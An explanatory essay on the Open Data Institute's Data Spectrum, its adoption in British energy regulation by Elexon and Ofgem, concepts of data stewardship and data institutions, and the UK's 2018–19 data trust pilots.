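# The Open Data Institute's Data Spectrum and data stewardship frameworks

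## What is the Data Spectrum, and what is it for?

The Data Spectrum is a vocabulary and diagram for describing data by who may use it and on what terms. It runs from closed to shared to open data. Closed data stays inside the organisation that holds it. Shared data is available to certain people or for certain purposes on stated conditions. Open data is available for anyone to access, use and share for any purpose under an open licence. The vocabulary comes from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit company founded in 2012 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. The ODI offers training, consultancy and free guides, and works on closed and shared data as well as open data. The diagram is available in English and nine other languages, and Britain's energy regulator has included the idea in guidance for the companies that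 run the gas and electricity networks.

The diagram is based on who has permission to use data. That permission usually comes as a licence, a statement by whoever holds the rights in a dataset of what other people may do with it. In Britain, being able to see data doesn't necessarily mean you can use it, because copyright or a separate database right may protect a collection of facts even when the facts themselves are on public display. For example, a passenger can read a bus timetable at the stop without asking anyone, but a developer who wants to copy every timetable in the county into an app, and charge for the app, may need the bus company's permission. If the company has published the timetables under an open licence, the developer already has that permission. Otherwise, the developer can ask for it, take a legal risk, or build something else.

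The two open licences that matter most here are the Creative Commons Attribution licence and the Open Government Licence. Both let anyone access, share and adapt the data as long as they credit its source. The ODI uses the Creative Commons licence for the graphics in its own *The Data Spectrum* (2020), so a consultant can reprint the diagram in a book without asking the ODI first. However, a licensor can license only its own rights. Even if a hospital holds the rights in its database, patients keep their rights under data protection law whatever licence the hospital chooses.

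### From closed to open

*Understanding our rights to access data*, a short online guide from the Open Data Institute, describes shared data as available only to certain people or groups, such as researchers, typically for purposes set out in a data sharing agreement. It describes closed data, such as sales reports, as private within an organisation. The Data Spectrum diagram is more detailed, with five positions along a line, each with a condition of access and an everyday example.

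| Part of the spectrum | Who has access | What governs access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | People inside the organisation | Employment contract and policies | Sales reports |
| Shared | Named people or bodies | A contract that assigns access explicitly | Driving licences |
| Shared | Members of a group | Authentication | Medical research |
| Shared | The public | A licence that limits use | Twitter feed |
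| Open | Anyone | An open licence | Bus timetable |

Anyone with a browser could read the Twitter feed in the fourth row, yet the ODI classes it as shared because the company's terms limit what readers may do with it. Public-access data is a useful name for data that everyone can see but whose terms restrict reuse. Much of the text that developers collect from the web for AI is public-access data. Public-sector data is different. It is whatever government bodies hold, and it can sit anywhere on the spectrum, from a bus-stop register to a tax file.

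Gavin Starks, the ODI's first chief executive, designed the spectrum with Adrian Philpott. He recalls that when the ODI opened in 2012, ministers were giving talks promoting a revolution in "big, open, personal data". "Big" refers to volume, "personal" to whom the data describes, and only "open" to permission. Audiences came away confused, or worried about their own records. The ODI first tried a graphic that separated the three ideas, but it wasn't good enough. By Starks's count, it took many hundreds of presentations to reduce the graphic to a single line based on the question "Can I use the data?"

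The ODI's web page for the diagram is dated September 2020, but the diagram is older, since Starks was already looking back on it in 2019. Because he designed the spectrum and counts it among his proudest work, his account is better evidence of what it was for than of whether it reduced confusion. Still, the spectrum is useful precisely because it focuses on permission and ignores so much else, including size. A parish council's tiny list of grit bins may be open, while a supermarket's enormous record of every sale is closed, so a developer can't infer permission from size.

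### Starks's second definition

By 2019 Starks had come to think that the middle of the spectrum needed a clearer definition. He recalled that during his time at the ODI, the staff gave examples of shared and closed data but did not try to solve the problems of either, which lay outside the organisation's remit. He thought that private companies held most shared data and were also most of its users. Usually two companies negotiate a licence between themselves, often through a complicated contract that involves third parties' rights, and the next company that wants the same data has to negotiate from scratch.

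Starks modelled his alternative on Creative Commons. A photographer who attaches one of its licences tells everyone in advance that they may use the picture, and an estimated 1.4 billion works carried one by May 2018. Starks wanted companies to be able to do the same for data they would not give to everybody, for example by announcing that a certain kind of organisation may use it for a certain purpose, for a fee. He also gave the example of the British Open Banking Standard, which sets out beforehand how banks share customers' data.

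So he proposed to sort data by how users get a licence. Open data kept its meaning, with "for free" written into the definition. Shared data would be data whose holder has published licences in advance for specific uses, along with open descriptions of the data and the terms so that search engines can find them. Closed data would require each user to negotiate a custom licence.

The two sets of definitions can put the same file in different categories. Suppose an electricity company gives a university hourly readings from its substations under a contract written for one research project. Under the ODI's definitions this is shared data, as described in the second row of the table. Under Starks's 2019 definitions it is closed, because another university would have to negotiate its own contract. If the company instead publishes standard terms that let any university use the readings for research,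 along with a public description of what the files contain, the same readings are shared data under both definitions.

Starks's version is more informative for someone who wants data, because they can learn from it whether to expect a form or a negotiation. It is less helpful to someone worried about where data has gone, because "closed" data in his sense could include files that dozens of outside firms already hold, each under its own contract.

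Starks later founded Icebreaker One, a non-profit that promotes data sharing for climate purposes. In July 2021 it published policies on licensing, sensitivity classes and access conditions for energy data, but not the legal text of the licences. It also keeps its own definitions of open, shared and closed data, which it cites in *IB1 Assurance*, a scheme that grades organisations on identity checks and data governance. In practice, licences offered in advance almost require such a scheme, because a company cannot safely promise its data to "any accredited network planner" unless somebody has checked who the planners are.

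### The spectrum as regulation

The spectrum has come closest to having legal force in the energy sector. Elexon, the company that administers the rules for settling accounts in Britain's electricity market, issued data rules in October 2024 for a platform on which market participants exchange data. The rules credit the ODI's spectrum and divide data into four classes. Open and closed data mean roughly what they mean to the ODI. Public data is available to everybody with some restrictions on usage, and shared data is available to a limited group, possibly also with restrictions. The ODI's spectrum counts public data, such as a Twitter feed, as shared data, whereas Elexon puts it in a separate class.

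A fourth class makes sense because the ODI's spectrum combines two things that can vary separately, who may have the data and what they may do with it. Public-access data is available to anyone, but with limited permissions. A file shared with twenty laboratories has a tiny audience, though the laboratories may be free to do nearly anything with it. It is not obvious which of the two is more open, and a fourth class at least gives them different names.

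*Data Best Practice Supporting Information* (2025), from the gas and electricity markets regulator Ofgem, uses the same four levels and also credits the ODI. It defines open data as having "no restrictions", which is slightly too strong, because Ofgem also tells companies to publish open data under one of the two licences that require users to credit the source.

Ofgem's larger step was to choose a default. The spectrum itself does not prescribe how open a dataset should be. Under the eleventh and last principle of Ofgem's guidance, however, companies are to treat their data as "presumed open", an idea from an earlier expert group, the Energy Data Taskforce. A company must therefore give a specific reason to withhold data, and people who request it do not have to justify their request. Ofgem developed the guidance with Energy Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, according to *New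 Ofgem licence condition to require Data Best Practice by networks*, by the centre's Richard Dobson.

The reason must come from a check that Ofgem calls triage. A company first picks out a coherent dataset, rather than everything in its systems. It then looks for five kinds of problem: personal privacy, security, harm to the public interest, commercial harm that would end up hurting consumers, and legal prohibition. If it finds one, it looks for the smallest change that would make publication safe, such as deleting some fields, delaying release, merging records into totals or adding random noise. If no change is enough, it considers giving a fuller version to a narrower audience. It must record what it found and decided, and offer a contact for people who want to challenge the result. Elexon's procedure is similar, but it begins with a provisional class and repeats the cycle until all stakeholders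 agree.

Ofgem uses a hypothetical but realistic example of a file that shows how much spare capacity each substation in an electricity company's area has. Developers of housing or solar farms would like this file because it tells them where they can connect. The company calculates the spare capacity from the maximum load each substation can take and the demand that its monitors and smart meters record. The raw file has several problems.

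- Some substations serve a single customer, so figures for total and used capacity would expose that customer's consumption. The company finds those substations and shows only their available capacity. This also deals with the legal problem, which arises from data protection law.
- Live figures could help someone plan an attack on a network already under strain. The company holds them back for 24 hours.
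- A speculator could use the file to claim all the spare capacity and push up costs for later arrivals, including new housing. The company needs a process to stop people stockpiling connections.

The check for commercial harm finds none, because the network is a monopoly with a duty to support competition. With the remedies in place, every issue goes from amber to green, and the company publishes the processed file as open data, along with its description and the code used to process it. Under the ODI's definitions, the raw live readings remain closed, or become shared if the company gives known users access to them. Each version of a dataset therefore has its own place on the spectrum, and whether substation capacity data is open depends on the version.

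Unlike the others, the third remedy leaves the file unchanged and instead changes the rules for connecting to the grid, so the right class for a piece of data can depend on a policy unrelated to data. Users can also challenge a classification afterwards. In another of Ofgem's examples, an innovator who needs figures in near real time objects to a week's delay, and the company ends up publishing a few fields immediately and the full set a week later.

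The substation example comes from a draft that Ofgem issued for consultation in June 2025. According to its list of changes, the draft mainly altered who must follow the guidance and left the method as it was. The guidance had bound transmission companies, gas distributors and the national system operator since 2021, and local electricity distributors since 2023. Ofgem wanted to add the bodies that look after the energy market's detailed rulebooks, known as codes. Ofgem's *Expansion of Data Best Practice (DBP) as a Code Obligation* (2026) records that 26 of 27 respondents liked the aim, but most objected to the method, which was to amend existing licences before the new code managers had licences of their own. In January 2026 Ofgem therefore added only the company that runs the smart meter communication network. It settled the rest on 5 November 2026. Under Ofgem's *Code manager standard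 licence changes*, each code manager must use "best endeavours" to follow the guidance from the day it receives its licence.

As Ofgem extended the guidance to more companies, it also grew more nervous about openness. *Securing Open Data in Energy* (2026), an Ofgem consultation that ran until July, kept the presumption of openness but proposed a stricter triage. Ofgem expected more data to be shared and less to be open. It cited attackers' growing use of AI and attacks on energy infrastructure, including one in Berlin in January 2026 that cut off 40,000 households for more than four days. It also described aggregation risk, where files that are harmless on their own become harmful when combined.

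Open files can be combined to reveal data that a company has withheld. Imagine a rural substation that serves one farmhouse. The company redacts the farmhouse's demand and publishes only the substation's available capacity, 17 kilovolt-amperes (a unit of electrical load). If another open file gives the substation's maximum as 25, anyone can subtract to find that the farmhouse's demand is 8. Ofgem's guidance tells companies to consider what other data is open and to revisit old decisions, but Ofgem concedes that the sensitivity of a single dataset gets harder to predict as more data becomes available. A file's position on the spectrum therefore depends partly on what other data is public.

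### What a single line leaves out

Even a correct classification on the spectrum does not show whether the data is any good. An open file can be wrong, years out of date or impossible to interpret. Ofgem's guidance addresses these problems separately, with openness as one of its eleven principles and others covering description, quality and compatibility between datasets. The spectrum also omits price. Starks included "for free" in his definition of open data, but two shared datasets can occupy the same position on the spectrum when one is free and the other costs more than a small charity's annual budget.

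The omission of consent seems more serious. The diagram's medical research example looks the same whether the patients agreed to the research or nobody asked them. The ODI evidently saw that a scheme of access classes did not cover such matters, because it helped to develop a principle on data ethics for the energy guidance. The innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult proposed this principle in its *Response to Ofgem's Data Best Practice Guidance consultation*. The eleven principles in Ofgem's 2025 draft include no such principle, though the draft recommends the ODI's Data Ethics Canvas to companies looking for possible harms to the public.

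Criticising the original diagram for leaving out price, quality and consent seems unfair to me, because it was meant to define terms, not set rules. Starks and his colleagues wanted to stop ministers from talking about three things as if they were one, and a diagram with those details would have been useless in a presentation. This defence works less well for the vocabulary, because the meaning of "shared" is still unsettled. The ODI's definition includes public-access data, Elexon's excludes it, and Starks's in 2019 depended on whether the holder had published terms in advance. This matters once a regulator attaches duties to the words, because somebody then has to apply them to actual files.

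The Data Spectrum doesn't show who decides whether data should be open, shared or closed. Choosing who decides is part of what the ODI calls stewardship, and Ofgem's 2026 proposals are almost entirely about that choice. Under the first option, network companies would send their data to a central body for triage. Under the second, the companies would triage their own data, and the central body would run a largely automated check and could reject files. Under the third, the companies would carry on as now, with better guidance and training. Ofgem scored the options 14, 16 and 13 out of 25 and leaned towards the second. All three use the same definitions of open, shared and closed. A network company knows its own substations best, but a central body that sees every company's files together has a better chance of noticing when they reveal something sensitive.

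## What do data stewardship and data institutions mean?

The Open Data Institute (ODI) defines data stewardship as collecting, maintaining and sharing data. Whoever does this work decides who gets access to the data, for what purpose and to whose benefit. An electricity company is practising stewardship when it withholds a file about its substations, and so is a central body when it overrules the company.

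Some of those decisions come long before anyone asks for a copy of the data. The Open Data Institute's *Our theory of change* divides the use of data into three activities: stewarding data, creating information from it, and deciding what to do. In one example, a community keeps data about local drains, somebody turns the data into a map, and the council uses the map to decide where to send a maintenance team. If the community records only the drains on main roads, the team won't know about a blocked drain in a side street, even if the data has an open licence.

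### Hoarding and fearing

The ODI argues for stewardship by describing two bad futures. In the first, which it calls the oil field, organisations hoard data. A few of them collect most of the value, while everyone else bears side effects such as risks to privacy. In the second, the wasteland, people fear data. Nobody addresses their legitimate concerns about who has it, so they avoid services or withdraw consent. The remaining data may then be misleading as well as scarce, because the people who withdrew may differ from those who stayed. The ODI hopes instead for a third future, the farmland, where data brings wide social and economic benefits.

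The ODI recommends openness and better data skills to reduce hoarding. To reduce fear, it recommends ethical checks, fair access and consultation with the people whom data affects. These remedies can conflict. For example, a hospital that opens its records to more companies reduces hoarding, but it may also give patients a new reason to refuse consent. Good stewardship is supposed to avoid both hoarding and fear, so a steward can't simply open all data or lock it all away.

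The argument works well against anyone who thinks that locking data away is always the safe choice, because leaving medical records unused also does harm. It is less helpful for decisions about a particular dataset, because the ODI offers no test for telling excessive fear from sensible caution. Its image of a wasteland presents missing data as a loss, but warehouse workers who expect their employer to use location records against them may reasonably want no records at all. The ODI drew this picture in 2017 and later decided to update it for a different reason. According to *The ODI five year strategy 2023–2028* (2023), the people the ODI consulted wanted more about how leaders could professionalise data work inside their organisations.

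### Data institutions and their six roles

A data institution is an organisation that stewards data on behalf of others, often for public, educational or charitable aims. The term is new, but the Open Data Institute applies it to mapping agencies, statistics offices and archives, some of which have done this work for hundreds of years. The institute lists six roles for data institutions, and one organisation can play several.

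| Role | Example | What the example does |
|---|---|---|
| Protect sensitive data and grant restricted access | UK Biobank | Lets researchers apply to use genetic and health data from about 500,000 people |
| Combine data and return insights to contributors | HiLo | Analyses safety data from about 3,500 ships |
| Create open datasets for a cause | OpenCorporates | Publishes open data about companies |
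| Act as gatekeeper for data that others hold | ADR UK | Provides secure access to the UK government's administrative data |
| Maintain standards, identifiers and other infrastructure | Open Banking Limited | Sets standards for sharing bank customers' data |
| Help people steward data about themselves | Open Humans | Lets people explore their health data and offer it to citizen science |

In March 2021 the Open Data Institute published short case studies of six data institutions, including three from the table. They began in very different ways. UK Biobank is a charity that collected samples and health information from volunteers aged 40 to 69. By March 2021 it had received £244.3 million, mostly from the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, and it charges researchers enough to recover the cost of access. The Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, set up Open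 Banking Limited in 2016. The nine largest banks and building societies pay for it and must follow its guidelines.

HiLo began in 2014 as a joint project of two shipping businesses and a consultancy, and it now charges subscriptions. Around 55 companies send it accident data every month. Fires and lifeboat accidents are so rare that each company learns more from the pooled data than from its own records. The ODI credits HiLo with cutting lifeboat accidents by 72% and engine room fires by 65%. However, the ODI gives no comparison with ships outside the scheme, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement HiLo caused.

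As the table suggests, a steward doesn't have to hold the data. ADR UK is a gatekeeper for records that belong to government bodies, and Open Banking Limited mainly looks after the rules for moving data from banks to apps. But all six organisations influence who can use data and how.

The word "often" in the definition means that a data institution doesn't need a public aim, so HiLo, which serves shipping companies that pay for its analysis, qualifies easily. But when the Open Data Institute describes its research programme on data institutions, it omits "often", which makes a public aim compulsory. HiLo could still claim one, since sailors benefit from fewer fires, but so could almost any company whose product prevents accidents.

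The definition also excludes some things that the name might suggest. Funders, auditors and advocacy groups strongly influence how people use data, but they tend not to steward it themselves, so the ODI calls them "institutions". The definition leaves out laws, codes of conduct and social norms too, although data protection law is an institution in a wider sense of the word. A list of data institutions therefore omits much of what shapes its members' behaviour. For example, UK Biobank's conduct depends on data protection law and on its funders, neither of which would be on the list.

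### The research programme

In June 2021 the Open Data Institute (ODI) launched *The Data Institutions Register*, a public list of data institutions. It began with 70 organisations, and the ODI warned that these were skewed towards those it had already come across, such as British public bodies. To be added, an organisation must steward data as a central part of its purpose, and do so on behalf of others for public, charitable or educational aims. The ODI concedes that the definition "will always be a little ambiguous and subjective".

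The tests soon produced some debatable results. With funding from the foundation Humanity United, the ODI searched for data institutions concerned with workers' rights and supply chains, and found 31 more. The Open Data Institute's *Data institutions for labour rights and supply chains* explains why some candidates failed. Traffik Analysis used data for a social purpose but was not enough of an organisation, while GoodWeave, an advocacy group, did not steward data itself. Fashion Revolution was included because it stewards an index of what 250 large fashion brands disclose, though it is doubtful that an index is central to an activist movement's purpose. The ODI had been even looser in an earlier project with the World Bank, where, according to the Open Data Institute's *Data institutions in low and middle income countries*, it counted existing organisations that had added stewardship to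 their other activities.

Many of the institutions found in the search were based in the United States or Europe but collected data about workers in countries such as Bangladesh and Indonesia. A steward acting "on behalf of others" can therefore be thousands of miles from the people whose data it holds, and they may never have heard of it.

Besides the register and the case studies, the ODI ran a peer network with Microsoft, where organisations working with data learned from one another. It also advised on projects, including access to smart meter data and a research hub for eye health. Computer Weekly's *ODI sets up institution to promote public data sharing* reports that the ODI formed its own data institution for Open Referral UK, a public-sector data standard. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave a grant to widen the programme's reach and evaluate some of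 its work.

The ODI reports that the programme brought in more than £3.5 million over five years, with a gross margin of £1 million. The ODI thus sells advice on building the organisations it studies. This gives it a reason to define the category broadly, though it doesn't make its research wrong.

### Responsible data stewardship

The plain definition of a data steward includes companies that use data harmfully, such as one that sells people's location histories to stalkers. The ODI wanted a way to distinguish better stewardship from worse, but admits that its views on the matter had been "largely anecdotal". It therefore ran a study between June 2022 and March 2023, again with McGovern funding. *Responsible Data Stewardship* (Massey, Moriniere and Parkes, 2023) combined a literature review with expert interviews. The research involved 18 organisations from the public, private and charitable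 sectors in Africa, Europe and the Americas, which is enough to gather ideas but not to show what the field as a whole believes.

The resulting standard, which has five parts, is an "iterative, systemic process" of collecting, using and sharing data for public benefit, while reducing harm and considering how data can redress structural inequalities.

- *Iterative* means that stewards keep revisiting their decisions as circumstances change, and don't treat responsibility as a box to tick once.
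- *Systemic* means that they consider effects beyond their own organisation, which they can rarely control alone.
- *Public benefit* means that people other than the data's holder gain from it.
- *Harm* means that stewards look for ways their data could hurt individuals or communities and reduce them, often going further than privacy and security law requires.
- *Redressing structural inequalities* means that they take account of existing imbalances of power, for example by talking to the people in the data or changing who governs it.

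Global Relay's *Open Data Institute seeks to define responsible data stewardship* adds that the last part includes asking whether to collect certain data at all. This is a change from the argument about hoarding and fearing, because the warehouse workers' preference for no records can now be the responsible choice. When the Open Data Institute announced the study, it expected the standard to have dimensions such as openness, transparency and sustainability, but none of these became one of the five parts. An organisation could therefore meet the standard without publishing any open data.

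The study also found that people use the word "responsible" inconsistently. Some interviewees warned of "responsibility-washing", where a technology company adopts the word without changing its behaviour. Another said that "the fears in Europe might not be the fears in Africa". The ODI concluded that high-level principles are hard to apply on their own and may have limited impact.

That conclusion also applies to the ODI's own standard of "public benefit". If a drug company uses hospital records to develop an expensive medicine, some patients benefit and so do the shareholders, but the standard doesn't specify how much benefit to each is acceptable.

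In May 2024, the ODI published *Responsible data stewardship*, a set of eight case studies intended to make the standard more concrete. One concerns ABALOBI, a South African social enterprise whose app lets small-scale fishers record what they caught, where, when and by what method. ABALOBI trains fishers before they start collecting data. The fishers own their records, and ABALOBI needs their consent to share anything with outsiders. Many choose to share, for instance so that agriculture departments can monitor fish populations. The ODI thinks this benefits the public and helps redress inequality, because these fishers usually lack access to data.

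According to the same case study, ABALOBI was officially endorsed in 2015 as the catch management system for a new policy on small-scale fishing. This complicates the account of consent, because if fishers needed the app to comply with the policy, refusing to share data could have put them at a disadvantage. The ODI doesn't discuss this and may not have been able to, since it relied entirely on desk research in English. It also chose the eight cases from a list of more than 40 because they fitted at least two parts of the standard. They can therefore illustrate responsible stewardship, but testing whether the standard separates good stewards from bad ones would require examples of bad ones too.

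### Other accounts of stewardship

*Participatory data stewardship* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines stewardship as collecting, managing and using data responsibly, in a way that is "participatory and rights-preserving". It describes five levels of participation, each giving people more power than the last. A steward can inform people, consult them, involve them, collaborate with them or empower them to make decisions. These people include anyone the use of data might affect, even if the data isn't about them, and people missing from the data.

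The ODI and the Ada Lovelace Institute agree on a lot, but they would judge some stewards differently. If the managers of a medical database were careful and public-spirited but never consulted patients, the ODI could still praise much of their work. Its standard is mostly about results, and it says only that responsible stewardship "may" involve new communication with the people concerned. The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, treats participation as part of what stewardship means.

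However, participation does not guarantee people power over how their data is used. *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (Field Reid and Modhvadia, 2024), a later review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that some organisations rely on donated data but give the donors little control over its use. It also found too little evaluation to tell whether participatory stewardship delivers what its supporters hope. This weakens the institute's case as much as the ODI's, since neither yet has good evidence that its version of stewardship produces better outcomes.

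*Data Stewardship Decoded* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that the term itself is ambiguous and contested. People use it for a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary between organisations, and a set of principles. A company that promises to improve its data stewardship could claim to have done so by training its staff, appointing a data steward, joining a data cooperative or publishing a code of ethics. The ODI itself uses at least two of these senses, since its data institutions are often intermediaries and responsible data stewardship is a set of principles.

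Agreeing on definitions would help, as the paper recommends, but the proposed definitions differ in substance. *Wanted Data Stewards*, by the GovLab, an American research group, defines data stewardship as "systematic, sustainable and responsible management of data for public benefit". Under that definition, the company that sells location histories isn't a steward at all. The ODI's two-stage vocabulary seems better here because it lets us call the company a steward and then say that it is a terrible one.

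### Is the category too wide?

In its 2021 case studies, the ODI put the Office for National Statistics in the same category as Salus Coop, a health data cooperative in Barcelona. The statistics office runs the census, which people must answer by law, and reports to parliament through the UK Statistics Authority. Salus Coop asks members to donate health data under a licence that permits only non-commercial research, and members can change or cancel access at any time. In 2021 it was still trying to attract enough users and investment. Advice on recruiting members or reporting to parliament would be useful to only one of the two organisations.

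The ODI uses the term "data institution" broadly for two reasons. It sorts its register by role because labels such as "data trust" and "data commons" mean different things to different people. It also includes the statistics office to remind people who want new data institutions that the state already stewards data on behalf of others. The second reason is a good one, because anyone who wants to create a body to look after the nation's school records should first ask whether an existing public office could do the job. Experts from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, also used the broad term in their own data institutions project, which produced the *Trustworthy Data Institutional Framework* (2023).

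For practical guidance, though, the roles seem more useful than the category "data institution". The statistics office lets accredited researchers use unpublished data, so it can compare notes with UK Biobank about vetting researchers, even though one is a government body and the other a charity. The peer network is modest evidence for this, because its second and third groups each brought together organisations with more in common than being data institutions. According to the Open Data Institute, the second group was seven established organisations that all stewarded open data, including the foundations behind Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. They shared many problems, such as how to earn money without restricting access, and some decided that they needed similar networks of their own. For the third group, the Open Data Institute chose six organisations that worked on climate problems.

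The ODI's roles do not show who controls an institution. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2020 classification by Micheli and colleagues that sorts arrangements by who holds power and who benefits. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) argues that people confuse the debate by blurring cooperatives with trusts, unions and commons, and it reserves "data cooperative" for organisations that are owned by their members and whose members control their data together. These distinctions matter to a patient deciding whether to hand over medical records. A charity, a government department and a cooperative might all protect the records equally well and so play the same role in the ODI's register, but the patient could vote on what happens to the records only in the cooperative.

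## What happened when data trusts were tried?

In a data trust, independent trustees decide who may use data. The people or organisations that supply the data give the trustees some control over it, and the trustees must use that control for the benefit of others, much as a land trust looks after land for a local community. The British government took up the idea because AI developers wanted data that its holders would not release. Some holders worried about their reputations, some were unsure of their rights, and others saw no business case for sharing.

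In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed Britain's AI industry for the government. According to the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), they wanted government and industry to develop data trusts so that organisations holding data could exchange it safely with organisations developing AI. By data trusts they meant "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements", which might not involve trustees. In April 2018 the government promised to explore data trusts as part of its AI Sector Deal, a £1 billion package of public and private support. A month later, a parliamentary committee urged ministers to develop data trusts as a forum for striking better deals with companies that use public data, such as NHS records (Tech Monitor, 2019).

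In October 2018 the ODI defined a data trust more specifically, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". This definition did not fully suit the government's purpose, because independent trustees can refuse AI developers access to data. Jack Hardinges, who led the ODI's programme on data institutions, expected that data trusts would often add "a fairly significant degree of friction" to data sharing.

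### The three pilots

From December 2018 to March 2019, the ODI ran three pilots with money from the government's Office for AI and the funding agency Innovate UK. In each, it planned only to design a data trust, not to set one up. Wells (2019), in *UK's first data trusts to tackle illegal wildlife trade and food waste*, promised a blueprint by early spring. Alex Blandford, another member of the team, described the projects as "alphas" for testing an idea.

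In one pilot, the ODI worked with WILDLABS Tech Hub, a technology programme backed by six international conservation organisations, to look for ways to share data that could help stop the illegal wildlife trade. They consulted 18 experts, in places as far apart as Peru and the Mongolia-China border. They considered pooling shipping invoices and photographs of animals and animal products to train an app that would help border officers recognise illegal goods. They also considered sharing camera-trap pictures and sound recordings so that developers could train systems to alert rangers to gunshots or chainsaws.

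A data trust looked more useful for the border app. Academics had collected images for research, developers wanted them for software, and trustees could have decided between the two groups. For the pictures and recordings, however, Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, described a simpler opportunity, with cloud companies hosting open data for free, and it was unclear what trustees would add.

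The ODI called for more funding so that the wildlife project could continue. The partners were still looking for that money when De Silva and Maxwell (2020) described the project in *WILDLABS TECH HUB*. Sophie Maxwell ran the programme, so she would have known if a trust were operating. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) nevertheless says the pilot trained algorithms for border officers and rangers. This is probably an error, because the same document says the research covered only the first stages of design, and De Silva and Maxwell describe interviews and a report.

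The food waste pilot, with the British non-profit WRAP, was about sharing data between businesses. The government estimates that 100,000 tonnes of edible food from retailers and manufacturers goes uneaten each year, equivalent to 250 million meals. But companies define and measure waste differently. If a supermarket counts the bread it sends for animal feed and its supplier doesn't, adding their figures together is meaningless. The Open Data Institute hoped to design legal and governance models for measuring waste that other countries could reuse. However, several British schemes for sharing such data already existed, and too few data holders could spare the time to take part. The pilot ended without a clear case for a trust. A trust might have some value, but nobody could tell whether the benefits would exceed the costs and risks.

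In Greenwich, the ODI worked with the borough council and the Greater London Authority on data from city sensors. One plan was to combine data from parking sensors with commercially sensitive information from electric vehicle charging companies and car clubs, to make cleaner transport more attractive. Another concerned sensors that monitored and controlled a communal heating system in a block of council housing. A charging company might not want rivals to see which of its sites are busiest, and heating data could reveal when a tenant is away. After interviews and workshops, the ODI drafted a "data trust canvas" to test initial ideas, then recommended next steps towards a data trust for London.

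The Greater London Authority's *Smarter London Together Roadmap 2018–21* (2021) lists the pilot among the experiences that shaped two charters, one on public space and one on emerging technology. But London then chose a different approach to data sharing. In November 2020, the city's Recovery Board agreed on a federated system that "respects the sovereignty of data owners". This lets data holders keep the control that a data trust would require them to partly give up.

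### What would the trustees decide?

The ODI commissioned Bunting and Lansdell to work out how trustees should make decisions. They did not specify a detailed process for any of the three pilots, because each still had to settle its purposes and values, and they recommended more work with stakeholders on both. They also saw some risk in every pilot of developing technology before establishing what the trust was for.

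A clear purpose matters because trustees need discretion. Many data providers in the pilots wanted to control exactly how others used their data, but trustees add little if they must ask every contributor's permission for each new use. Suppose a conservation charity contributes rhino photographs for an app at airports, and a year later a seaport wants to use them too. If the trustees can decide for themselves, contributors will want to know how they will decide, and that depends mostly on the trust's purpose.

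### The dispute over trust law

The ODI also got legal advice from two law firms and Queen Mary University of London. Much of it concerned problems that any data-sharing scheme would face. For example, a car club in Greenwich that wanted to contribute its booking records would need a new legal justification unless customers had agreed to this kind of sharing when they signed up. It would also have to check that it wasn't breaking a confidence or a contract with another company. If someone else held intellectual property rights in the records, the trust would need a licence.

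The more contentious advice was about trust law, which the lawyers thought "inappropriate" for data trusts, according to Hardinges, largely because existing law does not allow data to become the property of a trust. Trust law seems a natural way to stop a data steward from serving its own interests, because trustees in English law own property but must manage it for the benefit of other people. Pinsent Masons, one of the two firms, reports that the ODI accepted the advice and recommended further work on corporate structures, including some that could operate internationally.

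In October 2019 the law professor Ben McFarlane questioned the lawyers' conclusion. He suggested that even if data cannot be trust property, people's rights over data can be. European data protection law gives people rights, such as the right to obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, and trustees could hold those rights and assert them for everyone at once. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, made a similar argument, though they acknowledged practical challenges.

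Their reply is strongest for data about people, so it would have helped only some of the pilots. The tenants in Greenwich have rights over records of their heating, but photographs of rhinos and records of unsold bread aren't about a person who could hold such rights. A photographer could put the copyright in a picture into a trust, but that copyright doesn't cover every fact someone might learn from the picture.

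The ODI said that its own work did not depend on the answer. It interpreted the legal advice to mean that a company or another legal form could impose the same independence and duties as a trust. Hardinges gave the example of the National Trust, which looks after parks and historic buildings and began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company. This position is reasonable for an organisation that wants to start building things, but the legal form may matter later. A company's members can usually rewrite its constitution, so they may find it easier to weaken duties written there than duties that trust law imposes.

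### From independence to loyalty

In 2020 the ODI changed its definition to say that a data trust "provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with undivided loyalty to the people one serves, as a lawyer must for a client. The ODI thought its earlier definition had implied this duty, but a steward can be independent without having it. For example, a panel of outside experts might be independent of a hospital but owe no duty of loyalty to its patients.

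The new wording excludes many organisations that look like data trusts. HiLo, for instance, works for the common benefit of its shipping companies, but such an arrangement need not create fiduciary duties. Hardinges thought that UK Biobank might qualify, because it is a charitable company whose directors also act as charity trustees. UK Biobank dates from 2006, so Britain may have had a working data trust twelve years before the ODI first defined the term. Its record would be better evidence about fiduciary stewardship than three months of workshops, although the effect of the directors' duties is hard to separate from that of generous public funding.

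Undivided loyalty is also harder to apply when the beneficiaries disagree. In the wildlife pilot, academics wanted to publish first and developers wanted the images immediately, so a trustee could not be wholly loyal to both. The trustee could be loyal to a purpose, such as reducing the wildlife trade, and judge both requests by it. This is another reason the pilots' unsettled purposes were a serious gap.

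### Trusts from below

The ODI mostly worked with organisations that already held data and might hand control of it to trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence instead wanted "bottom-up" data trusts, in which the people the data is about pool their rights and appoint trustees to exercise them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Trusts* (2019), a note of a workshop they helped to organise, explains the problem they had in mind, which is that existing approaches often expect individuals to spend their own resources asserting their rights through complex legal processes. These approaches also rely on ideas such as consent and ownership that no longer work well.

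The two models can produce very different organisations from the same data. Hardinges recalls hearing people propose "a data trust for Uber data" and wondering what they meant. Drivers might use their legal rights to obtain their journey records and give them to a new body that represents drivers, which could use the records to bargain with Uber over pay. Or trustees might decide what happens to the data Uber holds. They might have to consider passengers and city planners as well as drivers, and Uber would have to agree to the arrangement or be forced into it.

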